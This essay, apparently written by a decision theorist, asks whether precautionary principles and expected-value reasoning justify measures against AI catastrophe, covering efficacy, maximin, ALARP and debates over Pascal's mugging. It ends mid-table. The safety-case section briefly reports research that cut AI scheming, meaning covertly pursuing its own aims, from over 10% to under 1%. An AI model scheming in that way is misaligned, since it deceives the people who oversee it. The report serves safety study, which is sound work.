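The best-known versions of the precautionary principle differ a good deal in how they treat efficacy. The table gives the relevant wording. The wording for the European Commission and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is as quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). The wording for the philosopher Stephen Gardiner comes from a summary by Daniel Steel in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel also defends his own version.

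| Version | Words that bear on whether the remedy works | Efficacy required |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" | Some, in relation to cost |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | None | None stated |
| European Commission (2000) | Proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis" | Implied by a target level of protection |
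| Gardiner's maximin version | "the precaution assures that catastrophe will be avoided" | Complete |
| Steel's proportionality | None; "the less costly should be preferred" | None stated |
| Sunstein's catastrophe version | "the least costly means of achieving their ends" | Enough to achieve the end |

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which came out of a United Nations conference on the environment, does require some effect, since it covers only cost-effective measures and a measure that prevents nothing isn't cost-effective. But the rule is weak because it only bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies, provided they don't give uncertainty as their reason. A government that refused to sign an AI treaty because it expected other countries to cheat would not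 violate the principle.

Under the Commission's clause, an economic comparison of costs and benefits doesn't settle whether a regulation is proportionate, meaning whether it fits the level of protection that the authorities want. The clause requires only by implication that the regulation work, because a regulation can hardly fit a level of protection that it fails to deliver.

Steel's proportionality has two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the first test. Taken literally, these tests favour the warning on the login page, which does no harm and costs almost nothing. Steel can't intend that, and his method does consider whether a precaution works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have decision-makers first choose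 a safety target and define harm as a failure to meet it, so a warning that leaves the target unmet is not a remedy. Someone still has to choose the target, which for AI means deciding how much residual risk, q, to tolerate. Probably no measure would meet a target of zero.

Sunstein is best known as a critic of precautionary principles, but he accepts one, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators may adopt a large margin of safety, but they should also be cost-effective. This means choosing the least costly measure that achieves their goal, so a measure that would not achieve it is ruled out.

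Some less famous versions of the precautionary principle are more explicit that the remedy must work. Druzin and colleagues quote the international lawyer Arie Trouwborst, who calls for "effective and proportional action". David Resnik's version requires "reasonable measures", and he lists effectiveness among the criteria for reasonableness. Alan Randall's version calls for a remedy "more potent than R" if the evidence is stronger than E and the threat is more serious than T. A precautionary principle can therefore include efficacy as a requirement, but a person who appeals to "the" precautionary principle in an argument about AI may or may not be using a version that does.

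### When the remedy could be catastrophic too

Manson's main objection is to what he calls the catastrophe principle, in which the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is as weak as it can be: the activity need only possibly lead to it. Such a rule defeats itself in three steps:

1. If an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, we must impose the remedy.
2. The remedy could possibly cause a catastrophe as well.
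3. So the rule both requires the remedy and forbids it.

The objection has the same form as a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. For all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe out of prudence and rewards those who follow the evidence. The mere possibility of hell therefore supports unbelief as much as belief.

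Suppose the remedy is a worldwide ban on training more capable AI. Some years later, a virus appears that will kill nearly everyone, and only a system that the ban prevented could have designed a vaccine in time. Nobody can rule this out, so the catastrophe principle both requires the ban and prohibits it, however likely each danger is. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and the lack of a vaccine had a one in a million chance, a perfectly effective ban would lower the total risk by almost five percentage points, but the principle would still both require and prohibit it.

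Most defenders reply by strengthening the knowledge condition. Gardiner counts only outcomes that are, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "in some adequate sense 'realistic'", and Resnik counts only threats for which there are scientific arguments, such as an analogy or a good explanation of how the harm would occur. This rules out the god who punishes prudent believers, but less clearly the lost vaccine. Harari and colleagues, who want AI to slow down, grant that it could help to defeat cancer, and Nanda puts the chance of extinction from biological risks at 0.1% or more. The lost vaccine scenario requires both a lethal virus and a vaccine that only the banned AI could have found, so it is less probable than either part, but it isn't far-fetched. Resnik also holds that a threat can be plausible even if it is almost impossible.

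Steel explains that no fixed threshold of evidence can solve the problem, because the harms of some precautions will reach any threshold, and the rule will again recommend both for and against those precautions. He also rejects a reply by Per Sandin, who suggests that a precaution always concerns one danger in a given context. On this view, when a surgeon gives a patient antibiotics, the danger is infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is not at issue. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm merely because the decision is about something else. By the same reasoning, officials drafting a ban on AI can't ignore the vaccine just because their brief is AI safety.

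Under Steel's consistency test, if the principle would forbid the ban for the same kind of reason that it demands it, policymakers should drop the ban and look for a precaution that the principle can recommend without contradiction. They might, for example, exempt systems built for medical research. This may well be the better policy, but it may be less effective at preventing catastrophe, because a system that can design vaccines may also be able to help someone design a virus. The test, which Cheney's one percent doctrine lacked, does rule some policies out. Steel gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the principle can't justify if no version of it can consistently recommend a preemptive war in those circumstances.

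Randall replies more directly to a similar charge from Sunstein, who argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. Randall answers that the two sets of risks are seldom equal, and that a precaution should not increase the overall threat. This seems right, and it resolves the deadlock between the ban and the lost vaccine. But it does so by requiring us to estimate whether the ban would avert more than it would cause, that is, whether its Δ is positive, instead of relying on the possibility of catastrophe.

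### Maximin and a remedy that only lowers the odds

Several philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the available figures.

It gives an odd result for a measure that reduces a risk without eliminating it. Suppose the $34 billion measure from the earlier worked example lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%.

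| | Catastrophe happens | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | Everyone dies, $34 billion spent | $34 billion spent |
| Do nothing | Everyone dies | Nothing lost |

In the worst case, everyone dies whether or not the measure is taken, but taking it also costs money. If that money still matters once everyone is dead, doing nothing has the better worst case and is the maximin choice. If it doesn't, the two worst cases are equal and maximin gives no reason to pay. But on expected loss, with the deaths valued as before at $3.4 quadrillion, the two-percentage-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe is worth $68 trillion, two thousand times what the measure costs.

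Maximin would still rule out the measure if it cut the risk from 10% to one in a billion. It would favor the measure only if the residual risk were exactly zero, because the worst case would then be the loss of $34 billion. Maximin therefore justifies spending almost any amount on a perfect remedy, but nothing on one that leaves even a tiny risk.

This condition is easy to miss, as Catriona McKinnon's argument about climate change shows. She compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people take precautions that turn out to be superfluous, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. She argues that because the nightmare is so much worse, justice requires the precautions even if nobody knows how probable the nightmare is. But unnecessary expenditure is the worst possible outcome of taking precautions only if they are sure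 to work. If they might fail, the worst outcome is paying for them and getting the nightmare anyway. A similar argument for an AI pause would hold only if the pause were certain to succeed.

Sven Ove Hansson described a case in which the remedy might fail. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but will harm animals that drink the water. One scientific opinion is that the treatment will save the lake, another is that the lake will recover by itself, and a third is that it will die either way. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

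| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin requires leaving the lake untreated. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice, because treatment could lead to a worse outcome than doing nothing. His position is consistent, but few people who invoke precaution about AI would want to adopt it, because they would then have to reject any costly safety measure that might fail.

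Gardiner avoids the result by restricting the rule. He applies maximin only if the likelihoods are unknown or extremely insecure, the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. A measure that only lowers the odds guarantees no acceptable minimum, so the rule doesn't apply to it. He can also say that anyone who knows the risk would fall from 10% to 8% has probabilities and should use them. Steel objects that the restrictions make the decision too easy. Almost everyone would accept a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe at very little cost, but real disputes are about precautions that are expensive or might not work. Gardiner's rule fits one AI case well, in which a laboratory can decline to build something dangerous that nobody else could build, but it doesn't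 apply to most legislation.

Others prefer minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the lake would have recovered untreated or was doomed either way, treating it brings a regret of 5. If treatment would have saved it, doing nothing brings a regret of 7. Treatment is therefore the better choice under this rule. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favour minimax regret for precaution and show that it supports measures of uncertain effectiveness as long as the damage without them is large enough. They also recommend measures that do some good even if they fail in their main purpose, such as a climate policy that could also reduce local air pollution.

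Minimax regret can justify a partial remedy, but it is too permissive. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L and the measure costs C, the largest regret from taking the measure is C, and the largest from not taking it is L − C. The rule therefore justifies any measure that could avert the catastrophe and costs less than half the loss, however small the chance that it would. It would justify spending $34 billion to remove a millionth of the risk, which fails the expected-loss test even if catastrophe is certain.

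Minimax regret gives the opposite answer if the remedy might cause the catastrophe. In Hansson's example, a fourth scientific opinion might hold that iron acetate will kill a lake that would otherwise have recovered. Treatment then scores −17 and doing nothing scores 0, so treatment has a regret of 17 and the rule favors doing nothing. The regret of paying for a measure that causes a catastrophe is L + C, which is always more than L − C, the regret of forgoing a measure that would have worked. Minimax regret therefore rejects every costly measure that could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, even if the measure is a million times more likely to prevent the disaster than to cause it. Manson found the same weakness in the catastrophe principle, which also depends on which outcomes are possible and ignores how probable they are.

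### An obligation to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They reason that AI meets Principle 15's threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" because so many experts are alarmed, and that a lack of certainty is therefore no excuse for inaction. An international tribunal has linked precaution to a duty of due diligence, under which states must take "all appropriate measures" against damage by contractors they sponsor. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this, together with the right to life in human rights treaties, obliges states to regulate AI. The legal basis is open to dispute, since a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law.

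They also reply to John McGinnis, who holds that the certain benefits of AI outweigh a speculative risk. They argue that precaution calls for cost-effectiveness, which isn't the same as cost-benefit analysis. The distinction is sound. A cost-benefit analysis determines whether Δ × L exceeds C, while a cost-effectiveness analysis identifies the cheapest way to reach a given goal. A government can therefore carry out the latter without agreeing on p or putting a price on humanity.

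Identifying the cheapest way to reach a goal requires a view of efficacy, since a measure that doesn't reach the goal doesn't qualify. Druzin and colleagues conclude that Sunstein's principle "would justify regulatory intervention" because the worst case is catastrophic and conclusive evidence is lacking. They don't say there that the intervention would lower the risk. Elsewhere they write that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, so the ability to contain its spread is limited. This is a reason for alarm, as they intend, but it is also a reason to doubt that the rules they want would lower the risk by much.

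Their most specific proposal would require developers to show that they fully understand a product's dangers before selling it. A state that enforced this rule could keep dangerous products off the market. The rule would do less to prevent a disaster caused by a system still in the laboratory, or by a developer in a country without the rule.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Engineers in dangerous industries have a standard for dealing with partial remedies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose applying it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They focus on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished system is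 safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They say aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

Under their approach, a developer lists the hazards, eliminates those it can and reduces the others. It then documents the residual risk, and whoever is responsible for that risk decides whether to accept it or do more. At each step the developer must produce evidence that its controls work, which none of the precautionary principles in the table requires. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of risk reduction. That work cut scheming (an AI covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%, an efficacy of more than 90% against one behaviour. The reduction in the probability of catastrophe could be smaller, because the remaining cases could be the dangerous ones.

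A developer must keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that underpins British safety regulation. A risk meets this standard when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Since the improvement is Δ × L, this is the break-even test, deliberately weighted towards safety. Suppose a regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only if it is more than ten times the benefit. The $34 billion measure would then be compulsory if it lowered the risk by at least one in a million, compared with one in 100,000 under the ordinary test. A measure with no effect would never be compulsory, because any cost is grossly disproportionate to zero improvement.

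Engineers define risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues write that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite", so even a negligible chance of one would make a system too dangerous to deploy. They turn to ALARP because of this problem and suggest that it helps, since a developer may deploy once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works for a finite loss, however large, but any reduction in the probability of an infinite loss has infinite benefit, and no cost can be disproportionate to that. A developer would have to adopt a safeguard with one chance in a trillion of making a difference, whatever it cost.

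## Pascal's mugging and the probability that makes an offer one

Anyone who would pay any price for one chance in a trillion of averting an infinite loss is easy to exploit. A swindler only has to describe a large enough disaster and offer to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. People on both sides of the AI risk debate now use the term, often with different probabilities in mind.

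### The original offers

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

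The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest program that describes it gets longer. A short program can describe 3^^^^3, so adding another arrow makes the stranger's threat only slightly less probable. Someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes will therefore pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the money, but he worried that an AI built to reason this way would pay.

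Some readers replied that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might kill the people even if he is paid, or only if he is paid. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so paying is slightly more likely to help than to harm. They disagree about whether Δ is positive. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny positive Δ makes paying the better choice on expected loss.

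In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the case as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. In exchange for Pascal's wallet, the mugger offers to return the next day with a multiple of its contents. Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

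The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 days, compared with the one day he would give up. Pascal values days strictly in proportion to their number, so he hands over the wallet.

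In Bostrom's version, the minute probability is Δ, the probability that paying makes the difference. If missing the extra days counts as the bad outcome, its baseline probability p is practically 100%, because Pascal will miss them if he keeps his wallet. In Yudkowsky's version, the deaths are themselves almost impossible, so p is minute and Δ must be too. Someone who has only Yudkowsky's version in mind could easily conclude that an offer to prevent a probable disaster can't be a mugging.

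### God's coin

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that conclusion in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). He imagines a world where everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people.

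You say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger answers that it can't be one, because hell, the outcome he is offering to avert, has a 50% chance of happening and so isn't improbable. Thornley thinks that nobody would hand over a wallet in response, because paying has a negligible chance of preventing hell, even though the chance of hell is high. He concludes that the probability that paying prevents the outcome determines whether the offer is a mugging.

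Suppose a bajillion is a quadrillion. The stranger makes a difference only if he is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. The efficacy, e, is one in a quadrillion, and Δ is half that. With 10 quadrillion people at stake, paying saves five of them in expectation, which seems worth a wallet. Now suppose God uses a coin with tails on both sides. Hell is then certain without the stranger's help, but raising p from 50% to 100% while e stays the same only doubles Δ, to one in a quadrillion.

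One reader answered that in such a strange situation they might just hand over the wallet, since they could no longer trust their ordinary sense of what is likely. But the case doesn't depend on God. The stranger could offer to deflect an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and it would still be a mugging. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* doesn't use magic powers either. In it, a man in a quiet pub asks for a pint, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the realistic but infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

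Thornley uses the coin to correct two groups. Some defenders of AI safety say that it can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. This follows only with the further premise that if doom is likely, the person they are addressing has a good chance of averting it. Some critics say that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, and Thornley thinks they are wrong because the probability that one person averts an AI catastrophe "isn't that small". Critics who point only to the enormous stakes have also left out a premise, since a large L doesn't make Δ small.

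Another reader thought the argument attacked a straw man, because everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety already believed that the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley replied that this was his point, because that chance is "the right thing to focus on". These people are considering the right probability, but they still need a reason to think it is low.

### Four steps from a president

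Thornley argues that the chance of averting doom is high enough because the situation is still undecided and his readers are within about four degrees of separation of presidents and the heads of AI companies. Since a reader can influence those people through a chain of others, he says the chance is "way higher than 1 in a bajillion".

How much higher depends on how often people persuade each other. Suppose a message has to pass through four links to reach a president, and that the decision the sender wants would have a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe.

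| Chance that each link works | Chance that the president is persuaded | Chance of averting catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |

Even the probability in the last row is a hundred times higher than the one Pascal gave his mugger, so the argument supports "above one in a bajillion" if a bajillion is at least 10 quadrillion. But the three rows span a factor of 100 million, and we can't tell which is right from the fact that only four links separate a reader from a president. Degrees of separation measure who knows whom, and most people can't change their acquaintances' minds about much. People who want AI development to go faster are also only four links from the president.

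Showing that an offer is not a mugging is also much easier than showing that someone should work on AI safety. A person who instead gave $10,000 a year for forty years to the malaria programme that saves a life for about $4,500 would save about 89 lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a career in AI safety would save as many in expectation if its Δ were about one in 90 million. The Δ in the first row of the table is about 90 times higher than that. The Δ in the second row, one in 10 billion, is more than 100 times too low, though it is still a million times the mugger's probability. One reader asked Thornley for his own estimate, and how high it should be before someone devotes a career to the problem instead of taking simple precautions, as people do with seat belts.

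Another reader wrote that policymakers are fairly easy to reach, that many already distrust large technology companies, and that one conversation with a legislator or an aide does more than almost anything else. If that is right, ordinary people may need only one or two links in the chain to reach someone with power. But a legislator who agrees to a meeting still has to act, win over colleagues and choose a measure that works.

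The coin case also leaves out the possibility of harm, since the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas work on AI safety might make matters worse. A commenter pointed out that most people in the field seem to think some respected interventions raise the risk, and disagree only about which ones. Thornley accepted that anyone entering the field should consider the probability of causing doom as well as of averting it. Four degrees of separation raise both probabilities, because a reader who persuades a president to back a harmful policy has also made a difference. Closeness to power is therefore a reason to think that Δ is not negligible, but not a reason to think that it is positive.

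### When a government is deciding

The best reply on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, came from a commenter who thought that Thornley had misread the defenders. According to the commenter, defenders who say that p(doom) is high are usually answering a critic who accepts that strong action could lower the risk but still considers it a mugging, because the argument for acting seems to rest on the size of the stakes. A high p(doom) is enough to answer that critic. The commenter added that these arguments are typically about what society or the United States should do, and seldom about whether one person should change careers.

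If both sides accept that a government could remove a tenth of the risk, they disagree only about p, the probability of catastrophe. If p is 10%, the reduction in risk, Δ, is one percentage point, which nobody would call a mugging. Δ falls to one in 10 quadrillion, the odds that Pascal gave the mugger, if p is one in a quadrillion.

The other person in the exchange largely accepted this. They thought the premise that a high p(doom) brings a high chance of averting it was "way too doubtful to leave implicit" for an individual, but safe enough to leave unstated for the world or the US government. This seems right about the most drastic options. Governments could in principle ban the training of more capable systems and enforce the ban, and few people think the chance of this preventing an otherwise imminent catastrophe is as low as one in a quadrillion.

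Even if governments could avert a catastrophe, a given bill might not. Legislators vote on measures such as labelling rules or inspections, and everyone could agree that a worldwide ban would work but doubt that labels would do anything. The commenter also admitted some doubt about whether society can greatly reduce the risk. Critics who think that rival states would cheat on any agreement, or that nobody can control a superintelligence, don't accept that it can, and a higher p(doom) gives them no reason to change their minds.

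### What each side has to prove

Because Δ can't exceed p, a critic who shows that p is one in a quadrillion doesn't need to examine any particular law, donation or career. A defender has more to show, because a p of 50% establishes only that Δ lies between minus 50 and plus 50 percentage points.

| What someone establishes | What follows for Δ |
|---|---|
| p is minute | Δ is minute or negative for every measure |
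| p is large | Nothing about its size or sign |
| e is positive but minute | Δ is minute for that measure, whatever p is |
| p and e are both substantial | Δ is substantial, and the offer is not a mugging |

To dismiss every measure against AI catastrophe by arguing that p is minute, a critic has to be almost perfectly certain of the argument. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument that p is one in a quadrillion, but thinks the risk is 10% if the argument is wrong. Their overall p is about 0.1%, almost all of it from the 1% chance of error. Near-perfect certainty is hard to justify when prominent researchers are publishing estimates of 10% or more. Most critics would do better to argue that a particular measure is ineffective, although they then have to make that case for each measure separately.

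Averaging also helps a defender, who doesn't need to show that a research programme will succeed. If p is 10%, a 1% chance of removing a tenth of the risk makes Δ one in 10,000. But the defender needs evidence for the 1% and some assurance that the programme isn't just as likely to increase the risk.

### Matthews and the donation of $1,000

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's campus in California. His article for Vox, which also appeared on NextBillion as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), became one of the best-known versions of the mugging objection. When Matthews questioned the priority attendees gave to AI, they usually answered that it should still take priority over global poverty "even if there's a very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk", as *my expected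 value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes him. Their reason was that 10^52 people might live in the future, an estimate Matthews took from Bostrom.

Matthews objected that this logic could justify almost anything. If a wizard announced that humans were about to go extinct unless someone gave him $10 to cast a spell, by the same reasoning one should pay him. The wizard is right only if extinction is coming and his spell would prevent it, so the tiny probability that he is right is a probability of averting a catastrophe. Matthews's criticism of the argument he heard at the conference is correct, because its proponents conceded that their chance of lowering the risk might be minute and relied on the size of the future to make up for it, just as the mugger relied on the number of happy days.

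Matthews's more specific complaint, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), was about a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Matthews wrote that the donation might cut the probability of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, or by a far smaller figure that Alexander counts as 10^-66. The first reduction would save 10^35 lives in expectation, and the second a negligible fraction of one. Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risks well enough to tell which was right. Both reductions are estimates of Δ, so he could have made the same complaint even if he had believed that p was 90%.

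Under the heading "High-stakes and high-probability risks", MIRI cites Matthews's article as an example of the misconception that people work on AI safety because of a very small chance of disaster. This reply addresses p, the probability of catastrophe, which was not Matthews's complaint. It may correct a misunderstanding of why MIRI's staff do their work, but it gives a donor no reason to think that a $1,000 donation reduces the risk by more than 10^-17.

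Alexander did address Δ. He argued that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66, and made up a story to show how small it is. A researcher is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado sweeps him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that the presidential election is a perfect tie between Trump and Sanders, and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander puts the combined probability of these events at about 10^-65, so anyone who gives the donation a 10^-66 chance of working thinks the story is ten times as likely as the donation working.

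This rebuts the figure of 10^-66, but it doesn't show that the donation isn't a mugging. With 10^52 future lives at stake, $1,000 beats the malaria programme if Δ is above about 2 × 10^-53. A donation with one chance in 10^50 of averting catastrophe would meet that threshold, although those odds are far worse than the ones Pascal accepted. Alexander himself says that the argument from tiny probabilities is on "very shaky philosophical ground", and that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on it or use it very often.

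Alexander also writes that if Matthews insists on 10^-66, he should consider giant asteroids, whose yearly chance of hitting Earth is far higher and to which the same argument applies. But this compares a baseline risk, p, with Matthews's figure, which was a value of Δ. The argument also depends on the claim that a donation could help to detect or deflect an asteroid. That claim is plausible, but the frequency of impacts doesn't establish it.

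The result depends heavily on the number of future lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, even Matthews's generous figure of 10^-17 implies a cost of $12.5 billion per life saved. To match the malaria programme, the donation would need a Δ of about one in 36 billion. The guesses under Nanda's post ranged from $100 billion for a tenth of a percentage point to $10 billion for a whole one. If every dollar contributes equally, they imply a Δ between one in 100 billion and one in a billion for each $1,000. These values are at least a million times larger than 10^-17 and would make the donation roughly competitive without any appeal to the far future.

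Matthews was too strict in requiring donors to tell his two figures apart. If each is equally likely, the average Δ is 5 × 10^-18, half of the larger figure. A more serious problem is that the donation might raise the risk. If the donation is as likely to raise the risk by 10^-17 as to lower it by that amount, the average change is zero, and multiplying by 10^52 lives still gives zero. Donors can be very unsure how much their money helps, as long as they have some reason to believe that it helps on balance.

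### The standard answer

AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, a common reference for newcomers, describes critics who think the risks are "unproven and somewhat speculative" but enormous in scope. It replies that advocates don't ask anyone to ignore the improbability of disaster, because they think disaster is "actually quite plausible, and maybe even probable". This reply addresses the probability of catastrophe, and it meets the objection as stated because those critics doubt that the danger is real. A footnote adds that anyone with a good reason to think catastrophe extremely improbable should argue for that reason directly.

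A critic might also have good reason to think that no available intervention would prevent the catastrophe, and AISafety.info's answer does not address that objection. Addressing it would make the answer much longer, because no single estimate of efficacy covers alignment research, treaties and regulation.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* moves within a few sentences from the probability that a person improves the future to the probability of extinction. It criticises people who dismiss all work on existential risk by citing the argument that even one chance in a sextillion of "positively influencing the future" would be worth taking. It then says that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, give answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and never one in a sextillion. But the original figure was a person's chance of improving the future,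 so a researcher could consistently put extinction at 50% and their own chance of preventing it at one in a sextillion.

Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives a more complete reply in three steps. First, 1% is a very different kind of "very small" from the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Second, ordinary expected-value calculations work well for probabilities like 1%. Third, the chance that AI safety work reduces the risk is closer to 1% than to something astronomically small. The third step concerns the right quantity, but it most needs evidence, and Issawiki lists it as something to argue without supplying the argument.

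Yudkowsky has applied a fairly demanding version of this standard to his own institute, MIRI. In a discussion titled *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, he promised to disown an argument made on MIRI's behalf if it put the chance of "friendly" AI (AI designed to be safe for humanity) saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less. He explained that he doesn't take up long-term projects with such low odds, and that at least one effort against existential risk ought to have better ones. His threshold applies to the chance that a whole programme succeeds, so he could think doom nearly certain and still reject a programme that was too unlikely to prevent it.

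Others put the threshold for a Pascalian offer elsewhere. In one exchange, a participant estimated that almost any individual working on AI safety lowers the risk by about 50 in a million or less, and said that spending a career on such odds seemed Pascalian. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that people wouldn't normally call a lottery Pascalian if it had the same chance of winning, one in 20,000, and positive total returns. The first participant replied that it also mattered how much of one's time and resources one had to give. A lottery ticket costs only a few dollars, while a career takes most of what a person has to give. One chance in 20,000 of averting the extinction of eight billion people is worth 400,000 lives in expectation, so someone who turns it down is objecting to staking a career on such a small chance of success, even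 when the expected return is very large.

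## The difference one person makes and the difference many make

The size of Δ depends on who is acting. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%. On average, each person lowers the risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation in a population of eight billion. A researcher deciding whether to join them would use one in a million as her Δ, while a government deciding whether to pay for all of them would use one in a hundred.

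If each person costs $1 million over the life of the programme, the total is $10 billion, and the shares are as follows.

| Who is deciding | Contribution | Δ | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor | $10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| A researcher | One person's work | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| A laboratory | 500 people's work | 1 in 2,000 | 4 million |
| A government | The whole programme | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

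The cost is $125 per expected life in every row, because a smaller agent spends less and achieves proportionally less. If the donor and the government judge by expected loss, they should therefore reach the same verdict. They can differ only if they also care about the size of Δ itself, as people do when they dismiss a one-in-a-million chance as a Pascal's mugging.

These figures leave out a laboratory's power to refuse to build a dangerous system and a government's power to ban one, either of which could make Δ larger.

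### Average shares

The baseline for one researcher's Δ is the world in which the other 9,999 carry on without her. How much worse that world is depends on how the researchers' efforts combine, so her Δ can differ from the average share.

If the reduction in risk grows with the square root of the number of people, the first person to join lowers the risk by one in 10,000 and the last by only one in two million. If the work succeeds only when everyone contributes, losing any one of the 10,000 people loses the whole percentage point, so each has a Δ of one in a hundred. If any 9,000 of them would have been enough, each has a Δ of zero, although the group still lowers the risk by the full percentage point.

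People rarely know which of these describes their field, and that uncertainty moves the estimate of one person's effect back towards the average. Suppose the programme works only if enough people join, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to 10,000. The last person to join then has a one in 10,000 chance of bringing the total up to the number needed. Multiplying that by one percentage point gives one in a million again.

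A researcher's Δ also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. Hers is one in 10 million if the runner-up would have done it nine tenths as well. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the extreme case with a drowning child whom only one person has room to rescue. Abdullah is better placed to do it, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good. She rescues the child, who would have been better off if she had left the rescue to Abdullah.

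### Treating small chances as zero

Probability discounting is the rule that a decision-maker may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in the early eighteenth century to solve the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, though nobody would pay a fortune to play.

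The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that always following expected value can needlessly leave people with a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door". The rule needs a cut-off, and Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) gives the reasons behind three proposals for where to set it.

| Proposed by | Cut-off | Reason |
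|---|---|---|
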